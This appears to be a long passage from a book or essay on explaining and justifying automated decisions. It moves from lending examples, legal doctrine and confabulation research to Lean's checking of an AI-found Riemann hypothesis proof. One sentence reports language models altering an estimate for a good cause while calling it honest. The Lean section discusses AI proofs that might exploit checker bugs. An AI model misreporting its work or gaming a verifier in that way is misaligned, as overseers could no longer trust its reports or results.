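The toy lender could give its applicant reasons that are true and support the refusal, but that are not the reasons it refused her. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about how much this matters, and the answer affects how much anyone needs to find out about a model.

### Good reasons and actual reasons

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, whether or not it moved anyone. A motivating reason is the consideration that moved someone to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a tax on sugary drinks. The tax would reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but some ministers might support it because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks.

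Babic and colleagues describe the reverse case. John suspects he has a disease that spreads through blood and donates blood because the service will test it and tell him the result. His motivating reason makes his behaviour easy to understand, but it does not justify the risk to other people, since his doctor could have done the same test.

One good reason is rarely enough to justify a decision. The toy lender has a reason to refuse the applicant, because only 20% of similar borrowers repaid. It may also have a reason not to refuse her, for instance if a smaller loan would meet her needs at less risk. To justify the refusal, the lender has to show that the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it.

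Philosophers also disagree about whether normative reasons depend on what the decision-maker knows. Suppose the lender's file contains somebody else's debts. Objectivists would say the lender had no good reason to refuse, because the applicant owed nothing. Perspectivists would say the lender had a good reason if trusting the file was reasonable. On either view, the lender must reconsider once the applicant points out the mistake.

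Some reasons explain an action without being anybody's motive. In Shakespeare's play, Othello kills Desdemona over an affair that never took place. His motive is the supposed affair, but his belief in it explains the killing. This distinction is useful for models, which have no motives. The weight on debt can explain a low score, while the motivating reasons belong to the people who chose the features and the threshold. Both kinds of reason operated, because both helped produce the refusal.

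### Discovery and justification

In 1938 the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how a scientist arrives at a hypothesis (the context of discovery) from whether the evidence supports it (the context of justification). The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream is not evidence for or against the structure, which chemists accept because of experiments.

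The American philosopher Richard Wasserstrom applied the distinction to courts in *The Judicial Decision* (1961). A federal judge, Joseph Hutcheson, had admitted in 1929 that he waited for a hunch about who should win and then looked for legal grounds. Some lawyers concluded that written judgments were a façade. Wasserstrom replied with the example of a scientist who discovers a cancer vaccine by writing a thousand chemical formulas on slips of paper and drawing one from a hat. If the vaccine passes its tests, nobody should reject it because of how it was found. Similarly, a judge may start from a hunch, as long as the law and the facts support the ruling.

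Reasons found after a hunch can justify a judge's decision only if the judge is prepared to abandon the hunch when the reasons do not support it. A vaccine trial is a test because the vaccine can fail it. A judge who can find an argument for any hunch has not tested the hunch, and a lender whose staff can write a respectable letter for whatever the model decides has not tested the model's decision.

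### The argument that justification is enough

Babic and colleagues use the distinction between motivating and normative reasons to argue that people can trust a model without an explanation of its decisions. Their argument has five steps:

1. A good explanation of a decision has to give the motivating reasons for it.
2. Post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP cannot give these, because they only describe a simpler model fitted afterwards.
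3. A justification needs only normative reasons.
4. People can find and state normative reasons without opening the model.
5. People can therefore trust a model that is reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain it.

The evidence of reliability in the last step has to come from testing or the model's track record. Babic and colleagues compare such a model to paracetamol, which doctors trust although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain.

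Babic and colleagues' main analogy is with appeal courts. An American federal appeals court normally accepts the facts as the trial court found them and looks for legal errors. Even if the appeal judges suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor is too sympathetic to the police, they review the reasons in the judgment and do not try to find out what went on in the judge's mind. The trial judge may not know either, and several lines of legal reasoning can lead to the same result. Babic and colleagues want people to review automated decisions in the same way.

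Babic and colleagues give the example of Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. To justify his place, somebody would have to compare patients' needs, their chances of a successful transplant and the years of healthy life they stand to gain. Society may also insist that race or religion never play a part, whatever the consequences. Babic and colleagues doubt that a machine could provide such a justification, because facts alone do not determine which values should come first. They also see demanding a justification as a check on power, since it forces decision-makers to commit to something that others can challenge.

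The first step is stricter than it needs to be. As Othello's case shows, a fact can explain an action without being anyone's motive, so a method could explain a model's output without finding motives in the model. The better objection to post-hoc methods is that earlier experiments found them often unfaithful or uninformative.

Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, also put justification first. They argue that accountability requires justification, but that justification still requires an explanation of the right kind. They imagine a driver whose car loses a wheel a month after Ford serviced it. An account of the forces on the wheel and the molecules in the bodywork might be true, but the driver wants Ford to justify how the wheel could come off after a service.

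Their other example is a tool that lets Facebook users change their recorded gender, location or interests and see how their News Feed changes. Users might learn that they see certain posts because they are men from Wisconsin who like cats, but not why Facebook ranks posts by engagement. Gillis and Simons fear that such tools could distract people from that question. They want companies to answer it to regulators with real powers, because isolated users can do little with the information.

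For the toy loan, the equivalent questions are why the lender uses income and debt, why it set the threshold at 50, and why it offers nothing to people who fall below it. People made these choices, so the lender can give its reasons without any technique for explaining models. This is the best case for the fourth step of the argument.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, agrees that the need for an explanation comes from the decision and not from the kind of system that made it. But he concludes that lenders should not use opaque models to refuse loans, because a refusal needs an explanation. He adds that an explanation is useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and they could write those considerations into an ordinary program.

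Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how to weigh them. A law school might decide to consider only college grades and an admission test, and use a model to find the best combination. This is a good answer when the model receives only those two numbers, but a lender's model may receive hundreds of features, some of which may be proxies for things the lender must not consider.

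### Two lenders with the same decisions

Suppose two lenders, Ash and Birch, each receive applications from the same 1,000 people. Of these, 200 have low incomes and high debts and live in the east of the town, where most residents belong to one ethnic minority. The other 800 have high incomes and low debts and live in the west. Ash uses the toy table and refuses the 200. Birch's managers want few customers from the minority, so their program refuses everyone with an eastern postcode, which excludes the same 200 people.

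Both lenders send the same letter. It says that the applicant's income is low and her debts are high, and that only 20% of such borrowers have repaid. These statements are all true, and together they are a good reason to refuse the loan. If a justification needs only normative reasons, regardless of how the lender reached its decision, Birch's refusals are as justified as Ash's.

The difference becomes visible when other people apply.

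| Applicant | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt, east | Refuses | Refuses |
| High income, low debt, west | Approves | Approves |
| High income, low debt, east | Approves | Refuses |
| Low income, high debt, west | Refuses | Approves |

Birch's letter leads to the wrong prediction for both new kinds of applicant. It also misleads the people Birch refused. If one of them pays off her debts and applies again, Ash will give her 60 points and approve the loan, while Birch will refuse her again. The reasons that operated affect what a lender does next, so a letter can describe her finances correctly and still misstate why she was refused.

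Suppose nobody else ever applies, so that the two lenders' decisions never differ. Ash would have refused the same applicants, but Birch has still refused them because of their ethnicity. American employment law applies a similar principle. Since 1991, an employer has broken the law if race was a motivating factor in a decision, even if other factors also played a part. Proof that the employer would have made the same decision anyway limits what the worker can recover, but does not make the decision lawful.

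Birch's letter is a pretext, a respectable reason that conceals the real one. Workers who suspect a pretext often look for someone of another ethnicity in the same position whom the employer treated better. Birch's first 1,000 applicants include no such person, because everyone in the east has worse finances than everyone in the west. An auditor with access to the program could still detect the pretext by changing the postcode on one application and running it again.

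Birch might also have reached the same result unintentionally. Its developers could have given a model dozens of features, and the model might have learned to rely on postcode. Postcode would then explain the refusals without being anyone's motive, and the letter would still give a false account of them, even if nobody had lied. In such cases, the legal test may be whether the practice harms one group more than others without sufficient need, which resembles the charge against Earnest over college default rates. Applying that test takes evidence about outcomes and the reasons for the practice, much as Babic and colleagues recommend. Their approach therefore deals better with unintended effects than with concealed grounds.

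Some of Babic and colleagues' own examples show why concealed grounds are a problem. They describe a transparent and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs that reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding an algorithm can reduce trust in it. But if the algorithm were opaque, its decisions might look justifiable and patients might never discover the rule. They also accept that an appeal court would have to consider evidence that the trial judge took a bribe.

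In another version of the kidney example, 50 older white patients in poor health are in the queue ahead of 50 younger Black patients in good health. Babic and colleagues suggest that even this order might be justifiable if it resulted from a random draw. That justification holds only if there was a draw. A fair draw would put all the white patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so Tom would have good reason to ask for proof that one took place.

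A rule that race must play no part in a decision is likewise a rule about the reasons that operated, so the fourth step of the argument fails for this kind of justification. Tom needs evidence that race had no influence, though not necessarily a complete explanation of the model. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, recommend combining a statement of the institution's aims and values with descriptive records showing that it followed them. They argue that if an organisation claims its system is race-neutral but a decision looks racially biased, the person affected should be able to trigger a review.

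### Reasons that arrive too late

Courts have faced a related problem when public bodies defend a decision on new grounds. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission, which supervises securities markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission found no dishonesty, but it ruled that these shares, unlike everyone else's, could not become shares in the new company, and that the managers had to give them up at cost plus 4% interest.

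The Commission based its order on rules about trustees that it thought the courts had established. The Supreme Court held that those rules did not forbid what the managers had done. The Commission then argued that its long experience of reorganisations supported a strict rule. This might have been a good reason, but the Commission had not relied on it when making the order. The Court held that it must judge an order on the grounds the agency had acted on, and sent the case back.

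The Commission reconsidered, gave reasons based on its own experience, and reached the same result. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new decision in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson objected in dissent that the Court was approving the same order it had recently rejected. The managers gained little, but the Commission had to make the judgement it was responsible for and state it in a form that a court could review.

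Canadian law has a similar requirement. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies. An official cancelled his citizenship certificate, relying on an exception for the children of certain foreign government employees. In 2019 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in his favour because the official had not dealt with strong arguments that the exception covered only people with diplomatic immunity.

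*Distinguishing Reasonableness from Correctness* (Caselaw.Ninja, 2021) gives the test from that case. A court must consider the outcome together with the reasoning behind it, and ask whether the whole decision is "transparent, intelligible and justified". Where the law requires reasons, the official must have justified the outcome to the person affected, not merely reached one that could be justified. A court should not normally uphold the decision by supplying better reasons of its own.

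These cases limit the analogy with appeal courts. In *Chenery*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that an appeal court must uphold a lower court's correct result even if the lower court gave the wrong reason. This rule goes further than the analogy requires, but it exists because an appeal court can settle the legal question itself, so sending the case back would waste time. When the law leaves a judgement to an agency, a court cannot make that judgement for it.

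*Chenery* does not bind private lenders, but the same reasoning applies to them. If a consultant finds an excellent argument for a refusal a month after it was made, this shows that a lender could have refused on that ground, not that this lender considered it. The same is true if staff ask a language model to write a justification for a credit model's decision. A SHAP calculation made a month later is different if it faithfully describes the original model, because it then describes something that operated at the time.

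*Chenery* would not count against Birch, because Birch gave its reasons at the time. American courts usually rely on the official record and avoid questioning officials about their thoughts, but they make exceptions. In 2019 the Supreme Court considered a plan to ask about citizenship in the national census. The government said it needed the answers to enforce voting rights. The Court accepted that a citizenship question could be lawful, but it concluded from the evidence that the government's reason was contrived, and sent the decision back. Although the government had given its reason in time, the Court would not review a reason that did not match the evidence of how the decision was made.

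### Explaining a model by its beliefs and aims

There is also a case for explanations that leave out most of what happens inside a model. Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that people seldom need more than they would expect from a human official. When a council limits the height of new buildings, residents want to know that it wants to protect the local parks and believes tall buildings would spoil them. Scans of the councillors' brains would contain far more detail but be much less useful.

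Zerilli borrows the intentional stance from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. To predict a chess program's next move, a player can treat the program as if it knew the rules and wanted to win. This is much easier than following the electricity through the computer's circuits, and the player doesn't have to settle whether the program really has beliefs. Similarly, we could say the toy lender's model "believes" that low earners with high debts seldom repay and "aims" to predict repayment.

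For Zerilli, such an explanation is often good enough if it is brief and lets people predict what the system will do, including in new cases. It does not have to describe the actual computation. Somebody who knows the subject can then judge whether the beliefs attributed to the system are good reasons. For example, LIME's explanation of the wolf classifier attributes to it the belief that snow indicates a wolf. Anyone can see from this that the classifier is relying on a bad reason.

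Ash and Birch show that the result of testing a prediction depends heavily on the cases used. The belief that low earners with high debts seldom repay correctly predicts all 1,000 of Birch's first decisions, but it fails when a high earner from the east applies. Because a wrong explanation can fit every past decision, a tester has to invent cases in which the stated reason and the suspected one would lead to different results.

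Zerilli discusses a harder case, in which a model predicts reoffending from criminal history and age, both of which are correlated with race. An explanation that cited race would be misleading, since race is not an input to the model. But if the explanation accurately predicted the model's scores, it would still be valuable, because it would draw attention to a connection that people ought to investigate. A list of the features the model uses might be more faithful but fail to make that connection apparent.

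He also accepts that some decisions need deeper explanations. A model may recommend something because of a correlation that nobody understands. One model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, apparently because hospitals treated them more aggressively. People could judge the model's recommendation only once they knew about the treatment. Without such an explanation, they may know exactly which correlation the model relied on and still be unable to tell whether it is a good reason.

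Zerilli compares models with people, including a parole officer who secretly stands to benefit from a prisoner's release. The officer's beliefs about reoffending would not explain the decision until somebody discovered this motive. Zerilli thinks the models he discusses are too simple to have hidden motives, which is a fair assumption for a credit-scoring model. The assumption is less safe for recent language models, some of which changed an estimate to benefit a good cause while describing the estimate as honest. The people who build even a simple model may also have hidden motives, as Birch's managers did.

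### Whether people can explain themselves

Zerilli also argues that institutions should normally accept the same kinds of explanation from machines as they accept from people doing the same job. The human brain is at least as hard to follow as a neural network. Demanding a complete account only from the machine would be a double standard, unless some difference between the two justifies the demand.

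Psychologists have found evidence that people often cannot report what influenced them. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which they asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Of the shoppers, 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% chose the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone who was asked about it directly denied that it had mattered.

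Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using common-sense theories about what usually influences people, rather than by observing their own minds. In related experiments, outsiders who guessed what would influence somebody gave much the same answers as the participants themselves. Later researchers made a similar comparison with language models by replacing one model's explanation with another's.

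The stockings case also allows a more charitable reading. A shopper may have chosen the pair on the right because it seemed softer. Softness would then be her motivating reason, and the pair's position would explain why it seemed softer. Her account would be incomplete, as Othello's would be, but she would not have invented it.

People's accounts are harder to defend in experiments on choice blindness. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, and some gave reasons that could not have led to their choice, such as earrings that only the rejected face was wearing.

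In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried a similar trick with a survey of moral opinions. They secretly reversed two of each participant's answers and then asked the participant to discuss them. Of the 160 participants, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many gave coherent and sensible normative reasons for the opposite of their original answers.

Most of the choices in these experiments were quick and had few consequences, so a loan officer who spends an hour on a file and takes notes may report their reasons more accurately. But the experiments undermine the assumption that an official's sincere account shows what led to a decision. They support distrusting people and machines equally at least as well as trusting them equally.

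One reply is that people can be questioned and punished. A lawyer can ask a loan officer why she approved a similar application last week and check her answer against her emails for contradictions. If she says that only income and debt matter, her employer can hold her to this in later cases and discipline her if she ignores it. A language model can also be questioned, but its answer does not bind it in the next conversation, and punishment would have no effect on a credit-scoring model. This difference is real but limited, because a court or regulator can still question and punish the lender. It is more a reason to make some person or organisation accountable for the model than to demand a different kind of explanation.

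Another reply is that a fault in a model that decides millions of cases can do more harm than one officer's prejudice, which justifies investigating the model more thoroughly before anyone uses it. Suppose an applicant tries five lenders, and a different officer at each has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing her. If the officers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse her is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If all five lenders use the same model and treat its answer as final, the chance is one in five. The average error rate is the same, but the model's mistakes fall on the same people every time.

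Such an investigation is also easier with a model. Researchers can test employers for discrimination by sending them matching CVs under different names, but they cannot test one loan officer by giving her the same file twice, because she may remember it. An auditor can rerun Birch's program on every application, changing only the postcode. It is reasonable to ask a lender that uses a model for this evidence, even though a loan officer could not provide it.

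## Checking a conclusion without following how it was reached

To catch Birch's pretext, an auditor has to find out what made the program refuse people. Some conclusions don't need that kind of investigation because they come with a certificate, which lets other people check them without repeating the search that found them.

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633. One method is to try each prime number in turn. The first 23 primes, from 2 to 83, all leave a remainder, and the 24th, 89, goes in exactly 97 times. Someone could also notice that 8,633 is 93² − 4², which equals (93 − 4) × (93 + 4), or could simply guess. Confirming the answer takes one multiplication, because 89 × 97 is 8,900 minus 267, which is 8,633. The two numbers are an equally good certificate however they were found, even if the person who supplied them has no idea why they work.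 A route drawn through a maze, which helped people catch an AI's mistakes, is also a certificate.

A pair of factors shows that a number is not prime, but showing that the sum of two even numbers is always even takes a proof, because no list of examples can cover every case. Any two even numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers, so their sum is 2(a + b), which is even. A reader who checks these steps has checked the claim for every pair of even numbers. Published proofs are much longer and usually leave out steps that experts can fill in, so checking them takes skill, and errors can go unnoticed for years.

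### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people write proofs as code, with every step filled in. It treats a mathematical statement as a type of data, and a proof as a program that produces something of that type. Lean checks proofs much as many programming languages check, before a program runs, that a function declared to return a number never returns a word.

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks proofs. Other parts of Lean help people write proofs, and an AI model may write an entire proof, but the kernel tests each step of the finished proof against a fixed set of logical rules. A mistake anywhere else should therefore only cause the kernel to reject the proof. Authors can build on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians maintain together.

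Every proof also rests on axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. Mathlib normally uses three, one of which lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, which exposes any the author has added and any gap the author has filled with a placeholder.

These safeguards were designed mainly for people making honest mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks for proofs that may be meant to trick the software, and it counts all unreviewed AI-written proofs among them. A program searching for anything the kernel will accept might find a bug in the kernel instead of a proof. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try this without being asked to. But in 2026, AI models helped people find several bugs in the kernel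 and in other checkers.

Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers, since a false proof would have to get past all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision. It comes with a proof that it accepts only what is true in a standard model of set theory. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, so the two checkers are not completely independent. The proof also cannot rule out faults in the software that turns con-leche into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, to create a further checker called con-ron.

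### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The largest test of this system so far came in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, the function is the sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ..., and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. This implies a limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value, and thousands of published results had assumed the hypothesis.

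On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the archive had 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and no comments. Alpöge credited the decisive idea to Claude and wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He also wrote in the note that a version in ordinary prose would be more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called that figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages.

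Someone reading one line of the proof's code every second, without sleeping, would need more than six months to finish. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the computer checks he ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the day of the release. The independent checker nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on a large machine, and con-leche did so in just over three. The search for the proof had taken about six weeks, according to the timeline in Alpöge's note.

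The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certifying that both the formal statement and the proof were correct. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it. The main checks covered different ways such a proof could go wrong.

| Possible fault | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| The theorem is not really the Riemann hypothesis | Used Mathlib's existing definition, which experts had vetted, and confirmed with two separate tools that the archive proves exactly that |
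| The proof has gaps or extra assumptions | Listed the axioms and found only the three standard ones |
| A bug in one checker lets a false step through | Ran several checkers by different authors, in different programming languages |
| Hidden code interferes with the checking | Exported the proof as plain data that cannot run, and checked that |

A few of Sutherland's runs stopped without a verdict, but no checker found an error. Older versions of two checkers did not support one construction in the proof, and another checker exceeded its step limit on five files. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof, and the five files passed with a higher limit.

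Dozens of people also compiled the archive themselves and got the same exported proof. They reproduced the check without having to reproduce how Claude found the proof. Running Claude again on the same problem might have produced a different proof or none.

The proof is correct, but it had not yet given mathematicians an explanation. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

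### What people still have to read

Lean can check that the 17 million lines prove a certain formal statement, so nobody has to read them. Somebody still has to read the statement, because Lean cannot check that it is the one people had in mind.

Eight days before the Riemann announcement, Buzzard explained the problem in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard wrote a two-line version in Lean that looks right and compiles. But the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so his version is false. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean would then accept the proof.

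Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis takes one line. It means that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The number 1 is an exception because the function has no proper value there.) A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they formalised the theory of this function and its relatives, stated the hypothesis, and proved a famous older theorem about prime numbers. A badly wrong definition would probably have caused trouble in that work. They also published before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the definition to suit it.

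Other theorems need far more reading. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of a large class of mathematical objects. Buzzard counted about 5,600 lines of essential definitions behind the statement, and had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of one group on the list were wrong, the real group would probably be missing, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. This reasoning works less well for an error that makes the list too broad, because a broader list makes the theorem easier to prove.

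Sometimes the formal theorem is not the paper's main theorem. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, 290 results came with Lean code. According to Buzzard's Xena post, the code for about 38 of these does not state the main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Someone who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

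A theorem can also assume what it is supposed to prove. Anyone can write a Lean proof of "if X, then the Riemann hypothesis", where X restates the hypothesis. The proof would compile, and the list of axioms would look normal, because X is part of the statement. McBurnett describes a case of this in a human proof. Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page argument for the Riemann hypothesis on the same day as Alpöge. About ninety people, working with coding agents, translated it into Lean and found that it depended on one step equivalent to the hypothesis. Writing the argument in Lean forced them to state that step separately, where readers could see how much it assumed.

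### How much reading there is

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) measured how much people need to read to check ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 MB, 379 times the 55.6 KB of statements that people need to read. But the statements were harder to read than their length suggests, because they contained 218 definitions written specially for these files, even for notions that other mathematicians had already defined. Readers had to compare each definition with the usual meaning. According to the project's own records, AI agents reviewed the whole set, with no human expert.

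One of the ten results was a counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes. Within a day, a critic objected that the groups in the proof lacked a property the conjecture requires. An OpenAI mathematician rebutted the criticism, but people were still arguing four weeks later. Kallel and El Louadi take no side, but they report that the formal statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the usual way. If so, the groups must have the property, because the kernel accepted the proof, and nobody needs to follow the construction to settle that point. It is harder to tell whether all of the file's other definitions are right. For example, one covers only certain sizes of mathematical space, and an expert has to judge whether this matters.

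Even careful projects can get such details wrong. The Kepler conjecture concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, which fills about 74% of space. Inside a finite ball, the density can be slightly higher, by up to some constant divided by the ball's radius. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2017 observation that the formally proved version allowed a different constant for each packing, whereas the intended version had a single constant for all of them. The difference is like that between "everyone has a bank" and "there is a bank that everyone uses". A kernel would check a proof of either statement without revealing that someone had meant the other.

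Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can take over the work of checking that a formal statement matches an informal question. For a machine to check this, someone would first have to write the question formally. Someone would then have to check that version against the original question, and so on, until a person judged that the words and the symbols mean the same thing. The argument shows that the last step cannot be a proof, but not that a person must take it. An AI model can also compare a formal statement with a question and give an opinion, though that opinion would be fallible, like an expert's, and would lack the certainty of the kernel's check.

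The judgement could be difficult or almost trivial. Thousands of people can read Mathlib's one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but few know both Lean and the mathematics behind Connes's conjecture. Those few may soon have too much to read. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let groups of AI agents work on six areas of science and engineering, and within weeks had more results than they could review in months.

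### Whether a proof has to explain

Some philosophers object that this kind of checking misses the purpose of a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians have traditionally been able to understand the ideas in a proof, share them and use them elsewhere. A proof also gave readers a reason to believe the theorem without taking anybody's word for it, since they could in principle go through it themselves.

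The argument is older than AI. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to a finite number of cases, too many for any person to go through, and used a computer to check them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the result brought an empirical element into mathematics, because people now had to rely on a computer having worked properly. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, also draws on the dispute to observe that a proof can certify that a conclusion follows without clearly explaining why it holds.

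Later work mostly answered Tymoczko's worry. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts how Georges Gonthier completed a new proof of the four-color theorem in 2005 using Coq, a proof checker with a small kernel like Lean's. People could now trust a general checker that had also handled many other proofs, instead of a program written specially for this theorem. But Gonthier's work did not make it any easier to see why the theorem is true.

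Mathematicians already trust each other's results outside their own specialities, as De Toffoli and Duede accept, which also weakens the complaint that people now have to rely on others. Fukui gives examples. The original classification of finite simple groups was spread over hundreds of articles, and no referee ever read all of it. After years of work on the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, the referees were reportedly only "99% certain" that it was right, and the question was settled only by a formal proof completed in 2014. Anyone with a sufficiently powerful computer can rerun the checks of the Riemann proof, which is more than most mathematicians can do for a long proof outside their field.

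The complaint about understanding is stronger. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematics. Some failed proofs have been exceptionally valuable because of the ideas in them. They also cite the mathematician Yehuda Rav, who in 1999 imagined an oracle that could tell whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought such an oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, because people develop new methods and concepts while looking for proofs.

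The opposing position, which Weatherall and Wolfson call the Standard View, is that an ordinary proof justifies a theorem because someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. Jeremy Avigad, a leading defender, adds that a formal proof is enough to justify the theorem. The disagreement is smaller than this suggests, because Weatherall and Wolfson say that justification is not their main concern, and Avigad accepts that mathematicians value other things in a proof besides correctness. The Lean proof is enough for someone who only needs to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, for instance because their own theorem depends on it. Refusing to call the Lean code a "proof" would give them no reason to doubt the result. But anyone who wants to know why the hypothesis is true, or to use the same ideas on another problem, needs an explanation.

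Understanding can also come later. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and on the same day five mathematicians published a short version that people could follow. Experts have also worked out how an October proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis works, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). This work has only begun for the full hypothesis. Fukui reports that a rewritten proof appeared five days after the release, with a compact edition of 112,827 lines, about 150 times shorter than the original. A 265-page guide for human readers followed, but readers have to take thirteen steps on trust.

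The mathematician Terence Tao wants his colleagues to give less credit for proving something first and more for explaining and simplifying proofs. According to McBurnett, Tao thinks AI has a mixed record on exposition so far, because it tends to explain trivial points at length and interesting ones too briefly.

### Why the loan has no certificate

Checking without understanding worked for the Riemann hypothesis because the question was exact, the test took much less work than the search, and people had good reason to trust the checkers. The toy loan example meets none of these conditions.

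The question "Should the lender refuse this applicant?" is inexact because the answer depends on how much risk the lender should accept, what it owes to people with low incomes and whether it could offer a smaller loan. Every expert accepts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, but lenders, applicants and regulators do not share a definition of a good lending decision. "Would she repay?" is more exact, but the lender can test it only by lending her the money and waiting, which is slow and risky. The lender and the applicant also have no checker they both trust. The lender's staff can review the decision, but they work for the party whose conduct is in question. An outside reviewer has no agreed rules that would settle the matter the way the kernel's rules settle a proof.

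Parts of the decision do allow this kind of check. Anyone with the table can confirm that a low income and high debts give a score of 20, and that 20 is below 50, just as people can add up their own SCHUFA points. A programmer could use Lean to prove that Ash's program gives the same answer whatever the applicant's postcode. No such proof could exist for Birch's program, because its answer can change with the postcode. A regulator could therefore demand this proof from both lenders without knowing how either program was made.

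But somebody would still have to read the statement and decide whether it covers what matters. A program can ignore postcodes and still use the default rate at the applicant's college, which may disadvantage the same people. A proof that the program is "fair" would need a formal definition of fairness, and the lender and the applicant might disagree about that definition. The lender's only evidence about whether applicants like her will repay is how often the program has been right about other borrowers.

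## Relying on a system's record of being right

A lender that has no certificate for its refusals can still cite its program's track record, such as having been right about nine borrowers in ten. Philosophers disagree about whether such a record can justify believing the program's next prediction without an account of the reasons for it.

### Reliabilism and Mr Truetemp

Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly produces true beliefs. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the best-known version in 1979. It counts eyesight and memory as reliable, but not guesswork or wishful thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), he left the required share of true beliefs vague, but it has to be well above half. The believer does not need to know that the process is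 reliable.

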